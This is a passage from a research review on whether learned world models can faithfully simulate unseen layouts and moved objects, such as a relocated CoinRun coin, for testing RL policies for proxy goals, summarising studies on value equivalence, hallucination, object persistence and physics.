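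Visual quality is a poor guide to whether a world model helps an agent make decisions. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2025) let agents preview the results of possible actions in a world model before choosing one. In one task, an agent had to recognize an object that was partly hidden or seen at an awkward angle. It succeeded 50.3 percent of the time without a world model and 58.3 percent with Wan2.1, an off-the-shelf video generator. Further training Wan2.1 on videos paired with actions, from buildings not used in the test, raised the success rate to 62.6 percent. Success rates were higher when the predicted views more closely matched the actual results of actions, but models with high visual scores did not reliably do better. In a robot-arm task, where contact matters, the best world model raised the same agent's success rate only from 44.5 to 46.5 percent.

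Zhang and colleagues also warn that in unfamiliar environments, video generators may reproduce patterns from their training data or fail to respond to the actions they are given. *WorldArena* (2026) found a similar gap between visual quality and usefulness. The commercial generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the best visual scores but gained little on robot-specific measures. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) distinguishes more generally between judging a generated video and judging the decisions it makes possible.

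### Models that are good enough for some policies

A world model can also be useful without rendering a scene at all. Many planning algorithms need to know only how much reward lies ahead. The value of a state is the total reward that a policy can expect from there on, with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. These algorithms start with a guess $v$ at the value of every state and improve it with the Bellman operator, which adds the immediate reward to the discounted guess for the next state:

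$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\; s' \sim p}\big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s') \,\big]$$

Here the model supplies the reward $r$ and the probabilities $p$ of the next state. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define two models as value equivalent, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if

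$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal{V},$$

where the two operators come from the two models. Planning that uses only these policies and functions then gives the same results with either model.

Training a model for value equivalence can make good use of limited capacity. In experiments with small models, Grimm and colleagues found that it led to better policies than training to predict the next state. They also interpret MuZero, a DeepMind system that plays Go, chess and Atari games, as an application of the principle. Its model predicts rewards, values and which moves MuZero will choose, but not the next image.

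The ten-cell corridor shows why this is a weak basis for testing. Every recorded episode has the coin in cell 10, so a model that tracks only the agent's cell and gives a reward for reaching cell 10 predicts the right value for every policy in the training level. But the model contains no coin for a tester to move. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up, notes that models of this kind can disregard aspects of the environment unrelated to the task. An object that never varies during training is easy to disregard, and a test for goal misgeneralization may depend on that object.

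The guarantee also covers only the policies in $\Pi$. Suppose that there are $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, and that the rewards are known. Grimm and colleagues prove that with $m$ sufficiently different policies and $k$ linearly independent functions, the set of value-equivalent transition models has a dimension of at most

$$|S|\,\big(|S|\,|A| - mk\big).$$

In a corridor with ten cells and two actions, this reaches zero only with two policies, such as "always left" and "always right", and ten functions, which leave only the true model. If $\Pi$ contains just "always right", an equivalent model can predict anything for a move to the left, so it would be useless for testing whether a policy turns back for a coin. Because value is a total, a model can also get the value right while merging two routes that earn the same reward. A tester who wants to know the policy's goal needs to know which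 route it took.

MuZero's models become less accurate for unfamiliar behavior. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 agents to balance a pole, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence earned. The predictions were accurate over a few steps but worsened for longer sequences, even under the agent's own policy. Errors were larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

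The same pattern appeared when He and colleagues used a model from one stage of training to evaluate the agent's policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. Early models made large errors when evaluating later policies in the pole and landing tasks. This was less clear in Breakout, where the test covered only five steps.

MuZero plays well despite this because its learned policy guides the search toward familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. Without that guidance, planning with the learned model failed completely in the landing task and Breakout. A tester looking for unfamiliar behavior can't rely on that guidance. These results cover one algorithm in three deterministic environments, and He and colleagues suggest that models that also reconstruct images might generalize better from little data.

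### Where hallucinations arise

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* gives the most detailed account of what goes wrong in models that do render the scene. Hansen and Wang collected 65,600 episodes from 210 simulated control tasks, including robot arms, walking figures, mazes and arcade games. They used 200 tasks for training and held out the other 10 as new environments. They trained a model with 350 million parameters, following the Dreamer 4 recipe. Each task has a working simulator, so they could compare every prediction with the truth.

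They distinguish three kinds of hallucination, each from a different stage of the model.

*Perceptual* hallucination happens in the tokenizer, before the dynamics model makes any prediction. The tokenizer may redraw an unseen maze with the agent and the goal in the correct places but with the walls of a maze from the training data. The dynamics model then predicts from the wrong maze. This error is particularly dangerous for the proposed test because the picture can look flawless. A tokenizer trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end might move the tester's coin there or leave it out.

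*Action-marginalized* hallucination is the failure to respond to actions described earlier, which makes the model more like a video generator than a simulator.

*Scene-diverging* hallucination builds up over several steps until something impossible happens, as when the ball in Pong goes out of play and then teleports back.

Hansen and Wang measure the tokenizer's accuracy in decibels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and MSE is the average squared difference between the original image and its reconstruction, the score is

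$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{1}{\text{MSE}},$$

so ten more decibels mean a squared error ten times smaller. Their tokenizer scored 38.3 decibels on tasks from its training data and 17.3 on the new ones. That corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 1 percent of the brightness range on familiar tasks and 14 percent on new ones. The tokenizer of Wan 2.1, which had trained on a far larger collection of video, scored 36.6 decibels on the same new tasks, about the same as on the familiar ones. After further training that included the new tasks, Hansen and Wang's own tokenizer reached 38.0.

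A frame can have a high peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) even when an important object is missing. For example, if a frame of 224 by 224 pixels is perfect except for a missing coin of 8 by 8 pixels, and the coin differs from its background by half the brightness range, the PSNR is still about 35 decibels.

Hansen and Wang use a shuffle test to detect when a model ignores actions. The model predicts one step ahead from real history, once with the correct actions and once with actions taken from other examples. They count actions as ignored when the error with the wrong actions is less than 1.1 times the error with the correct ones. The ratio was 1.59 on the ten familiar tasks they chose for comparison and 1.12 on the ten new ones, just above the threshold.

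The baseline for longer rollouts repeats the last real frame. The model beat this baseline by 3.0 decibels on the familiar tasks but was 12.4 decibels worse on the new ones. Most of that gap came from the tokenizer. Training only the dynamics model on 50 random-action episodes from each new task still left the rollouts 11.3 decibels worse than the baseline. Training the tokenizer on the same episodes as well made them 2.7 decibels better than the baseline.

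### Three warning signals

The study also tests three signals that could warn of a hallucination without any comparison with the real environment:

- The round-trip residual. The tokenizer decodes a predicted code into an image and encodes the image again. If the code has changed a lot, the prediction was probably one that the tokenizer cannot represent properly.
- Flow instability. If the dynamics model's estimate of the finished frame keeps changing in the later denoising passes, it has little to go on.
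- Inter-seed variance. The model predicts the same step several times from different random noise, and the signal measures how much the predictions differ.

All three also rise when a lot is moving in the scene, so Hansen and Wang divide them by the amount of motion. In 9,000 test sequences of 24 frames, each signal then had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the error of the rollout. (A value of 1 would mean that the signal sorted the sequences perfectly from best to worst.)

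However, all those sequences were new recordings of the 200 training tasks. The average round-trip residual was about three times as high on new tasks as on familiar ones, so it does respond to unfamiliar environments, but the study reports no correlation for individual rollouts on the new tasks. Both signals may also miss a confident substitution. If the tokenizer has replaced an unseen maze with a familiar one, the wrong maze may survive decoding and encoding, and repeated predictions may agree on it. These limits matter most to a tester, who needs to know whether a particular rollout in a new configuration is wrong.

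### Is it mainly a matter of coverage?

Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is primarily a problem of data coverage. In maps of four tasks, it was concentrated where the training data is sparse, especially at the edges of the region the recorded agents visited. Sampling the existing data evenly across tasks improved rollouts on the training tasks by 0.88 decibels and raised the shuffle ratio by 0.29. The strongest evidence comes from the new tasks, where they compared several ways of collecting 50 episodes per task.

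The "curiosity" method rolled out candidate action sequences in the world model, picked the one with the highest round-trip residual and carried it out in the real simulator. A search procedure then planned with each retrained model. It tried action sequences in the model up to 32 steps ahead, kept the most promising one and planned again after 16 steps. The planning score runs from 0 to 1, and acting at random scores 0.118.

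| New data | Reconstruction (dB) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 | 0.276 |
| Agent does nothing | 34.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 35.8 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | 36.1 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 35.9 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 37.1 | 0.362 |
| All of these | 37.9 | 0.390 |

Any data from the new tasks, even recordings of an idle agent, made the tokenizer far more accurate. But data from random actions made planning worse than it was with no new data. Hansen and Wang explain that random actions do not guarantee broad coverage, and that planning depends mainly on accuracy in the narrow region that leads to the goal. On that view, the data mainly needs to cover the places the policy will visit.

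Part of the difference in planning scores may come from where the planner starts its search, not from the world model's accuracy. The planner begins with suggestions from a policy trained to imitate the recorded actions, and these suggestions are better when the actions came from an expert than when they were random. This could also help explain why the model scored 0.256 on the familiar tasks, where its reconstructions were excellent, and 0.276 on the new ones, where they were terrible. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the tasks differ in difficulty. Each score also rests on only three episodes per task, so small differences mean little.

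A more direct test of the claim compares predictors of failure. Each is scored by the chance that it ranks a failing case above a sound one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The three warning signals scored between 0.87 and 0.94. Distance to the nearest training examples, a fairly direct measure of coverage, scored 0.81 for ignored actions and 0.73 for diverging scenes. The number of training frames from the same task scored only 0.60 and 0.53. The amount of motion in the scene, which is not a measure of coverage, scored 0.80 and 0.93.

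These figures do not refute the claim, because distance between compact codes is a crude measure and a frame count does not show how varied the frames are. They do suggest that some scenes are harder to predict than others, however well the data covers them.

The design of the model also matters. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) trained an image tokenizer on robot videos to produce codes from which the next code is easy to predict, and gave its decoder an earlier frame to work from. With the same training budget, world models that used the new codes had 15 to 24 percent lower errors on out-of-distribution data and over long rollouts. This gain required no additional data coverage, but it seems modest next to the improvement from 17 to 38 decibels that data from the new tasks brought.

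So "mainly coverage" is a reasonable summary of Hansen and Wang's results on new environments, as long as coverage includes the right actions and places. They say their evidence is limited to a 350-million-parameter model and simulated control tasks. It is not yet known whether the results extend to models with billions of parameters, or to real robots with noisy sensors and a partial view of their surroundings.

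If they are right, a tester who wants to simulate an environment absent from the training data will usually need some real data from it first. A person or a cautious script can collect that data, so the policy under test doesn't have to. On a physical robot, curiosity-driven exploration is riskier than either, because it steers the robot toward the situations that the model predicts worst.

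## Unseen layouts

An unseen layout is the mildest kind of novelty that a tester is likely to need. Walls, rooms, terrain or roads are arranged in a new way, but the parts and rules are familiar. If the same generator produced the layout and the world model's training data, the layout is only a new sample from the same distribution. Much of the evidence on layouts comes from such cases, and it is fairly encouraging. How useful this evidence is to a tester depends on whether the world model is given the layout or has to invent it.

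### Visible and invented layouts

A single image can show a whole maze from above, so a model only has to keep the walls in place and stop things from passing through them. In *Thinking in Frames*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Wan 2.2, an open video generator, on mazes of 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 cells. They then gave it pictures of new mazes and had it generate videos of an icon travelling to the goal. The icon followed the correct path exactly in 96 percent of new mazes of the training sizes, 90 percent of 7-by-7 mazes and 80 percent of 8-by-8 mazes. Using icons that had not appeared in training made little difference to the results.

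Success rates were much lower on routes longer than those in training, at 44 percent in 5-by-5 mazes and 32 percent in 8-by-8 mazes. This was partly because the videos were too short, since some routes that failed in 81 frames succeeded in 121.

Nobody could run a policy in this model, because it generates the route itself and takes no actions as input. But the result suggests that the walls of an unseen maze can stay the same for a whole rollout, though they sometimes change at the first step, as with the redrawn maze in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*.

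In most environments, the first frame shows only part of the layout. In *Navigation World Models*, Bar, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a model on robot videos paired with the robots' movements. Given a single photograph of an unfamiliar place, the model can generate what a robot would see as it drove on. What it shows around the first corner is invented, based on the places in the training videos.

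The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) says that predictions of hidden space help robots compare routes before they move, and that a usable estimate of what lies ahead matters more for this than realistic images. *WorldMAP* (2026) warns that too many unchecked predictions can mislead a robot and make its navigation worse.

A tester has a more basic problem. Let $o$ be the first frame, $m$ a complete layout, and $g(\tau)$ the outcome of the policy's path, as before. Even a perfect world model that receives only $o$ can predict no more than

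$$P\big(g(\tau) \mid \pi, o\big) = \sum_m p(m \mid o)\, P\big(g(\tau) \mid \pi, m\big),$$

which is an average over all the layouts that fit the frame, weighted by how common they are in the training data. The tester wants $P(g(\tau) \mid \pi, m^*)$ for one particular layout $m^*$. Suppose that $m^*$ has a dead end three screens to the right, with the coin on a ledge behind the character. A model that starts from the first screen will mostly draw ordinary levels, with no dead end and the coin at the far right. The rollout may be flawless as a simulation of some level, just not of the one that would have revealed the proxy goal. Repeating it many times gives a fair idea of how the policy does in typical levels, but unusual ones will seldom come up.

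Models also keep inventing parts of the layout after the first frame. Oasis, an earlier world model of Minecraft, let players place a few blocks and then filled in large structures nobody had built. Dreamer 4 did much better at building tasks, but its context covers only 9.6 seconds of play, as Hafner and colleagues note. If the character leaves a room for longer than that, the model has to invent the room again when the character returns.

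The obvious remedy is to give the model more of the layout. A tester can start from a recorded walk through the whole building, if the recording fits in the model's context, or supply the layout as a separate input at every step. Xu and colleagues do the latter with unseen combinations of full and empty parking slots.

### How varied the training layouts have to be

The most careful study of this question concerns a quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors, that finds its way with a depth camera. Zanatta, Malczyk and Alexis (2026), in *Flying on Imagination*, simulated a room 16 meters long and 7 meters wide with five floor-to-ceiling panels as obstacles. They varied the positions of the panels in four ways:

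- one fixed layout, with only the start and the goal changing;
- five fixed layouts, one of them the same as in the first case;
- a new layout in every episode, from a sequence designed to spread the panels evenly over the room;
- a new layout in every episode, with each panel placed at random, so that panels sometimes cluster.

For each case, Zanatta and colleagues trained a DreamerV3-style world model on recordings of scripted drone flights. They then gave each model one second of real observations from held-out recordings and had it predict the rest. Finally, they trained a policy in each model's imagined rollouts, while continuing to update the model, and flew each policy for 200 simulated episodes in each kind of room. They also tried a harder room with ten randomly placed panels.

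| Training layouts | Error of predicted depth in random layouts | Success in own layouts (%) | Success in random layouts (%) | Success with ten panels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed | 3.07 | 99.5 | 75.0 | 54.5 |
| Five fixed | 3.56 | 88.5 | 90.0 | 55.5 |
| Evenly spread | 2.50 | 92.5 | 89.5 | 72.0 |
| Random | 1.47 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 |

Almost all the failures were crashes. The policy trained on a single layout was nearly perfect in that layout but hit something in a quarter of the random rooms. Zanatta and colleagues suggest that fully random placement made learning harder for the fourth policy, since it did worse than the third with ten panels. But each row comes from one training run, and a 5-point gap over 200 episodes could easily be due to chance.

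In the second row, training on five layouts instead of one did not improve predictions in random rooms, yet the policy did as well there as those with far more varied training. This is probably because the flying policy receives a new depth image ten times a second, and each image corrects the model's internal state. A policy inside an imagined rollout gets no such correction. A policy's success in a new layout is therefore weak evidence that its world model could have simulated that layout.

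In the first set of real flights, with no further training, each of the four policies crossed a corridor with five panels in all three attempts. In an L-shaped corridor with industrial objects instead of panels, the policy from the single layout failed all three times and the other three policies never failed, so five layouts were enough here. The same caution applies to these results, because the drone could see where it was going and each policy reads the internal state of its own world model. The failures could be due to either the policy or the world model.

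Two other flights did test the predictions directly. In the first, the researchers cut off all sensor data after 2.5 seconds, and the policy then steered by the depth images and positions that the world model predicted. With all four models, the drone flew past two panels and came near a target 12 meters from the start without a collision. In the second, in a longer corridor, the drone alternated between 2.5 seconds with sensor data and 5 seconds on predictions alone. It covered 24.7 meters, 76 percent of that distance without sensor data. The prediction error grew from 0.030 in the first half second after a cut to 0.048 after five seconds, and fell again whenever the sensor data returned.

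This result is impressive, but the test was fairly easy. The corridors resembled the simulated room, the drone had been facing the obstacles before each cut, and no imagined segment in the long corridor lasted more than about five seconds. The model trained on a single layout also passed the first flight, which suggests that the task did not require much knowledge of other layouts.

Zanatta and colleagues did not test whether the world model trained on random layouts predicts the crashes when the policy from the single layout runs inside it. That experiment would matter most here, because the rooms would be unfamiliar to the policy but familiar to the world model, which is the combination a tester wants. It would take some extra work to translate the second model's predicted images into the internal states of the policy's own world model, which the policy needs as input.

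Earlier work with Procgen, a collection of 16 simple video games that includes CoinRun and generates new levels automatically, also suggests that training levels need a minimum of variety. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) trained MuZero agents on 10, 100, 500 or unlimited levels of each game and scored them on new ones. Some agents had a task in addition to MuZero's usual predictions, such as reconstructing the screen or predicting their own later internal states. The extra task hardly helped with 10 training levels but helped a great deal with 100 or more. With 500, it raised the average score on new levels from 0.50 to as much as 0.64, where 1 is the best possible. Images decoded from the internal states in the game Chaser showed that the ordinary model had lost the character's exact position within five predicted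 steps, while a model also trained to reconstruct the screen still had it.

More levels help only with what varies between them, so adding standard CoinRun levels would not prepare a world model for a moved coin.

### Regions known only from video

Video of a new place is usually easier to collect than video paired with actions. A person can film a building, but pairing the video with a robot's actions requires the robot to drive through it. Hafner and colleagues tested whether Dreamer 4 could simulate places for which it had only video. Minecraft has three dimensions: the Overworld, with its forests, deserts and oceans; the lava-filled Nether; and the End, with its yellow blocks and black towers. Dreamer 4 trained on video from all three, but received the players' mouse and keyboard actions only for the Overworld.

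They then gave the model 320 frames of real play from the Nether or the End, together with the player's next actions, and compared its next 16 frames with what had really happened. For comparison, they trained one model with no actions at all and another with actions for every region. On a scale between these two, the accuracy was

$$\frac{\text{PSNR} - \text{PSNR}_{\text{none}}}{\text{PSNR}_{\text{all}} - \text{PSNR}_{\text{none}}} = 0.76.$$

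A second measure, structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns instead of single pixels, came to 0.80 on the same scale. A model that ignored actions would score zero on this scale, however good its pictures were, so the two results mean that about three quarters of the benefit of having actions carried over to regions where the model had none. The paper describes the results as 76 and 80 percent of the fully trained model's scores, which is easy to misread.

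Training also required few recorded actions. In a separate experiment on the full 2,541-hour dataset, 100 hours with actions gave 85 percent of the benefit in PSNR and all of it in SSIM. Ten hours gave 53 and 75 percent, respectively.

The model carried over the effect of the controls, such as how the view shifts when the player moves the mouse. The experiment hardly tests whether the model can continue an unfamiliar landscape, because sixteen frames last only 0.8 seconds, which leaves little time for new terrain to come into view. The training video also already showed the Nether and the End. When trained without any video of the Nether, the model did poorly there, as mentioned earlier. For testers, this suggests filming the new place first and worrying less about recording actions in it.

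There is less evidence about roads. GenAD, a driving model trained on more than 2,000 hours of video from around the world, also worked on driving datasets it had not trained on. Wang and colleagues take this as proof that varied data lets a model generalize to scene types absent from its training. That conclusion seems too strong, since a new dataset may contain much the same kinds of junctions as the old ones.

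A car in traffic also lacks information besides the road layout, such as other drivers' plans. In *Ego-centric Learning of Communicative World Models for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Gao and Zhang (2025) had simulated cars share compact codes of their surroundings and their planned routes. This raised the accuracy of a car's predictions 60 steps ahead from 58 to 72 percent. The study did not measure how much each kind of information helped, and it did not test new road layouts. But its results suggest that some errors that look like poor generalization are due to missing information.

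### Practice levels and test levels

World models that invent layouts can be useful for training policies. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) recorded a million steps from 200 levels of each of seven Procgen games, using a mixture of expert, mediocre and random play. They trained a world model on the recordings, then a policy entirely inside the world model. Each imagined episode starts from a recorded frame and runs for 5 to 22 steps. Half the time, the method reuses starting frames from which the policy recently did better than its critic predicted, on the assumption that the policy still has the most to learn there.

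The policies then played new levels of the real games. In CoinRun, where the coin is worth 10 points, they averaged 6.20, against 5.31 for the best method that learned from the same recordings without a world model. In Jumper, the scores were 5.78 and 3.92. Much of the improvement came from the choice of starting frames. Policies trained in the same world model with random starting frames and episode lengths averaged 5.36 in CoinRun and 4.11 in Jumper.

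Dreamer 4's policy, trained on imagined rollouts that started from recorded play, also worked in new terrain to some extent. In 1,000 newly generated Minecraft worlds, it made a stone pickaxe more than 90 percent of the time, made an iron pickaxe 29 percent of the time, and found a diamond 0.7 percent of the time.

The scores on new levels measure how good the policies became, and a world model can produce a good policy without simulating any particular level correctly. If the model puts a gap where the real level has a wall, the policy still gets useful practice at jumping, but a tester learns nothing about what the policy does at that wall. Also, although Güzel and colleagues describe their method as training in imagined environments, an imagined episode is only a short continuation of a recorded level.

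### Layouts written out in text

The closest match between simulated and real results in new layouts comes from ALFWorld, a text-based household game. In a typical task, the agent uses commands such as "go to cabinet 3" to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the maze study, trained two language models, Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), as world models that predict the game's next reply. The training data consisted of 40,000 recorded episodes of GPT-4o playing 2,420 games, though accuracy leveled off at about 20,000 episodes.

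Seven language-model agents then played in the real game and inside each world model. The table gives their average success rates in percent.

| Test games | Real game | Qwen2.5 world model | Llama 3.1 world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.5 | 58.2 | 60.6 |
| Familiar room types, new layouts | 53.6 | 48.7 | 51.5 |
| New room types or layouts | 56.6 | 54.0 | 53.7 |

The world models slightly underestimated agents' average success rates throughout, but not by much more in new surroundings than in the standard games. The gap varied between agents. In familiar room types with new layouts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 87 percent of the time in the real game and 72 percent in the Qwen2.5 model, while GPT-4.1 did a little better in the model than in the real game. The averages therefore agree partly because errors for different agents cancel out.

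The match is good mainly because Li and colleagues started each game by giving the world model a complete list of the objects in the layout and their locations, including the contents of closed cupboards and drawers that the agent could not see. When the agent opened cabinet 3, the model only had to look up the mug in the list.

In the same study, the world model also had to invent search results for WebShop, a simulated online store. The agents completed 30 percent of shopping tasks in WebShop itself but only 22 percent inside the Qwen2.5 world model. Li and colleagues then replayed the agents' actions from the world model in WebShop. For GPT-4o, these replays succeeded at 56 percent of its normal rate. This rose to nearly 100 percent when the simulation started from real search results.

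Text makes the problem easier in other ways. It needs no image tokenizer, which could redraw the room, and ALFWorld's replies are so regular that the trained models predicted more than 99 percent of them word for word. A layout in the game is a list of named places and the things in them. The agent reaches any place with one command, so the model never has to work out a distance, a collision or the view from a different angle. Language models also start with a lot of relevant knowledge, such as the fact that a fridge cools a mug. With three examples and no training on the game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted 77 percent of the replies exactly.

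A tester could use the same approach wherever a written description captures everything that matters to the policy, as it may for an agent that shops online or manages files. The approach would not work for CoinRun, where success depends on the exact width of a gap and the height of a jump.

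## Familiar objects in unseen places and combinations

The moved coin is a familiar object in an unfamiliar place. A world model that keeps an unseen maze intact can still simulate the coin incorrectly, because a coin is harder to simulate than a wall. The model has to show the coin where the tester put it, keep it there while the character approaches, and reproduce what happens in the real game when the character touches it.

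### Does the object appear?

The simplest way to add an object is to paste it into the starting image. Researchers have done this with robot scenes in Google's video generator Veo. Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024) tried it in *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* with GameNGen, their world model of the 1993 shooting game DOOM. GameNGen predicts each frame from the last 64 frames and key presses, a little over three seconds of play. Its training data came from an agent learning the game, so it ranges from random button presses to skilled play. To test an edit, Valevski and colleagues changed one frame in a picture editor, filled the 64-frame history with copies of it and let the model continue.

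The model built by Valevski and colleagues ignored small local edits to its input frames. They attribute this to the noise they added to past frames during training, which taught the model to correct errors in its own earlier predictions. Without this noise, the picture deteriorated within 10 to 20 frames. But a small object in an unexpected place looks much like an error, so training with noise may keep long rollouts stable and also cause the model to erase an object that a tester adds.

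The researchers made larger edits by pasting a monster from an advanced level into an early one, and by moving walls, doors and pools between levels. The model usually included these in the scene and drew them from new angles as the player moved. For this experiment, the researchers had trained a separate version on recordings in which the agent started from random places. They describe the results as preliminary and give no success rates.

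World models can also add objects that should not be there. If a player keeps shooting at nothing, GameNGen may generate an enemy, because the recorded agent usually shot when enemies were present. In a test of a policy's goals, this could be worse than a missing object. If the players in the training data mostly jumped when there was a coin to reach, a jump by the tested policy might make a coin appear in front of it, and the policy would seem to be seeking coins even if it was not.

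Genie 4 accepts text prompts while it runs, so a tester doesn't need to edit a picture to add an object. The tester could let a policy get halfway through a level and then ask for a coin behind it, which editing the first frame doesn't allow. *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced the model's release to some of Google's paying subscribers on November 18, 2026.

However, Gemini language models interpret these prompts and plan events in the background. In a Google DeepMind robotics demonstration, a Gemini model writes a step-by-step plan and passes the steps to Genie 4 as captions while the simulation runs. A caption describing the next step might make it happen on screen regardless of what the policy does. A tester should therefore prompt only for the object, not for what happens to it.

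### Does it stay?

The most useful measurements of persistence come from Microsoft's World and Human Action Model (WHAM). In *World and Human Action Models towards gameplay ideation*, Kanervisto, Bignell and colleagues (2025) trained it on about 500,000 recorded sessions of *Bleeding Edge*, a 3D combat game for two teams of four. The largest version has 1.6 billion parameters, generates ten frames per second and receives only the last second of play as context. They wanted game designers to try out ideas in it, so a designer's edits had to persist in the play it generated.

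The researchers pasted a Powercell (an item in the game), another character or a Vertical Jumppad (a fixed part of the map) into recorded frames. They put the Powercell and the character in eight places each and the Jumppad in four, all plausible but new for the object. For each place, they gave the model the last edited frame, the last five or all ten, and generated ten one-second videos from each of these inputs, 600 in total.

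Seven of the researchers then scored the videos without knowing how many edited frames the model had received. They counted an object as persisting if it stayed recognizable for the whole second, or if it was a character that left the picture plausibly, for example by running out of view. Two people scored half of the videos and agreed on 90 percent of them. When they disagreed, the stricter score counted.

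| Edited frames | Powercell | Character | Vertical Jumppad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 45% | 58% |
| 5 | 86% | 85% | 98% |

Editing ten frames brought no significant further gain. A tester who pastes a coin into a single screenshot should therefore expect it to disappear about half the time in a model like this one. Editing a few more frames takes little effort and makes the coin more likely to persist.

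Kanervisto and colleagues found that edits persisted less often when they were small, blended into the background or were in an unusual spot. In one place, the Powercell tended to vanish or turn into another object or character. This is a problem for goal tests, because a coin is small and the test puts it somewhere unusual.

One second is also very short, and the scoring stopped just as the last edited frame dropped out of the model's context. If the model lost 14 percent of Powercells every second, only about a fifth would last ten seconds. The actual share could be higher, since a few difficult places may account for most of the losses, or lower, since later predictions depend entirely on generated frames. The researchers also chose calm scenes and had the player stand still, whereas a policy under test moves around, so objects leave the frame and have to reappear later.

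Newer models run for longer but have the same weakness. Genie 4 supports about a minute of continuous interaction. Google DeepMind warns that visual details and object permanence can drift, more noticeably in longer simulations, after several complex edits or when the user moves around the scene. Its predecessor, Genie 3, had the best memory of the twelve models in *WorldRoamBench*, but that test did not involve adding objects partway through. A cautious tester would start a new simulation for each configuration, make one edit and keep the run short.

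Discarding every run in which the coin disappears could bias the result. The model is probably more likely to lose the coin when it is off screen, and the coin goes off screen when a policy runs past it instead of turning toward it. The discarded runs would then be mainly those that reveal the proxy goal. It is safer to discard a run only if the coin vanished before the policy had a chance to reach it.

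### Does it behave correctly when touched?

The results on contact are mostly anecdotes. In one WHAM video, a pasted opponent attacked and damaged the player's character. Monsters pasted into GameNGen also moved, and they shot at and hurt the player. These examples suggest that an object's usual behavior can carry over to a new place. But monsters act on their own, and they presumably attack the player in every level where they appear. A coin does nothing until someone touches it, so the simulation has to produce the right response at the moment of contact.

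A model can draw good images of a scene before it has learned how the objects in it behave. Valevski and colleagues trained a version of GameNGen on 1 million recorded examples instead of 70 million. This version drew new viewpoints well, but players could not kill monsters in the game it simulated.

General video generators also have trouble with physical interactions. *PhysicsMind* (2026) tested seven of them on simple mechanics. In scenes that depend on an object's center of mass, all seven had overlap scores close to zero because they placed objects in positions that looked right rather than where the objects' weight required. The models did better at continuing a steady motion, although some objects ended up far from the correct position or reversed direction partway.

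*Apple-π* (2026) found that video models generally did worse on scenes that require several physical laws in succession than on scenes governed by one, such as gravity or the conservation of momentum. If a ball rolls off a table and hits a block, for example, its speed at the edge determines how it falls, and the fall determines how it hits the block. The models did worse on such sequences because they failed to carry positions and speeds from one stage to the next. They also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones, although the laws were the same.

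*Motion Without State* (2026) offers a way to check motion in new surroundings. It keeps the physical law and the starting state fixed and changes only the visible geometry, such as the shape of the track that a ball rolls down. If the ball starts at height $h_0$ with speed $v_0$, its speed at any point $s$ along the track should satisfy

$$v^2(s) = v_0^2 + 2 g_{\text{eff}}\,\big[h_0 - h(s)\big],$$

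where $h(s)$ is the height there and $g_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective strength of gravity. The ball should also never rise above its release height, and obstacles farther along should not affect it until it hits them.

This last condition gives testers a simple check. They can replay a fixed list of actions in two copies of a level, one with the coin in its new place and one without it. Until the character reaches the coin, its path should be the same in both. If the paths separate earlier, the edit has disturbed the dynamics, and a policy's detour in the edited level may have nothing to do with its goal. (If the model uses random noise, the tester has to repeat both runs and compare the averages.)

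The check doesn't show whether the model correctly predicts what happens on contact. As the corridor example showed, data in which the coin is always in one place doesn't determine whether touching it elsewhere gives a reward or ends the episode.

### New combinations in controlled experiments

Vast or secret training data makes it hard to explain why some edits work in a large model. Kang and colleagues avoided this problem by training small video generators from scratch on simulated scenes, so they knew exactly what the training data contained.

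Their first experiments used colored balls that obeyed a single law. One ball moved at a constant speed, two balls collided without losing energy, or one ball fell in an arc. The models had between 22 and 310 million parameters and trained on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million short videos. They received the first three frames of a new video, which is enough to work out the speeds, and generated the rest. The error is the average difference between the true and generated velocities,

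$$e = \frac{1}{N\,|T|} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{t \in T} \big|v_t^i - \hat{v}_t^i\big|,$$

for $N$ balls over the set $T$ of frames in which they are fully visible. Even the true videos score 0.010 on constant motion, because reading a speed from pixels is slightly inexact.

Within the training range, the error for constant motion fell from 0.022 for the smallest model and dataset to an almost perfect 0.012 for the largest. When the ball's size or speed lay outside the range, the largest model's error was 0.427, about 35 times as high. More data did not reliably reduce this error. The middle-sized model's error outside the range went from 0.433 to 0.328 to 0.358 as the dataset grew. An even larger model, with 456 million parameters, did no better.

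The second experiment tested new combinations of objects. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, such as jars, bars and fixed black balls. Objects fell and bumped into each other. Of the 70 possible combinations, Kang and colleagues set 10 aside for testing and trained models on 6, 30 or 60 of the others, with 100,000 videos of each combination. Human judges marked 67 percent of the videos generated for the unseen combinations as physically implausible when the model had trained on 6 combinations, and 10 percent when it had trained on 60.

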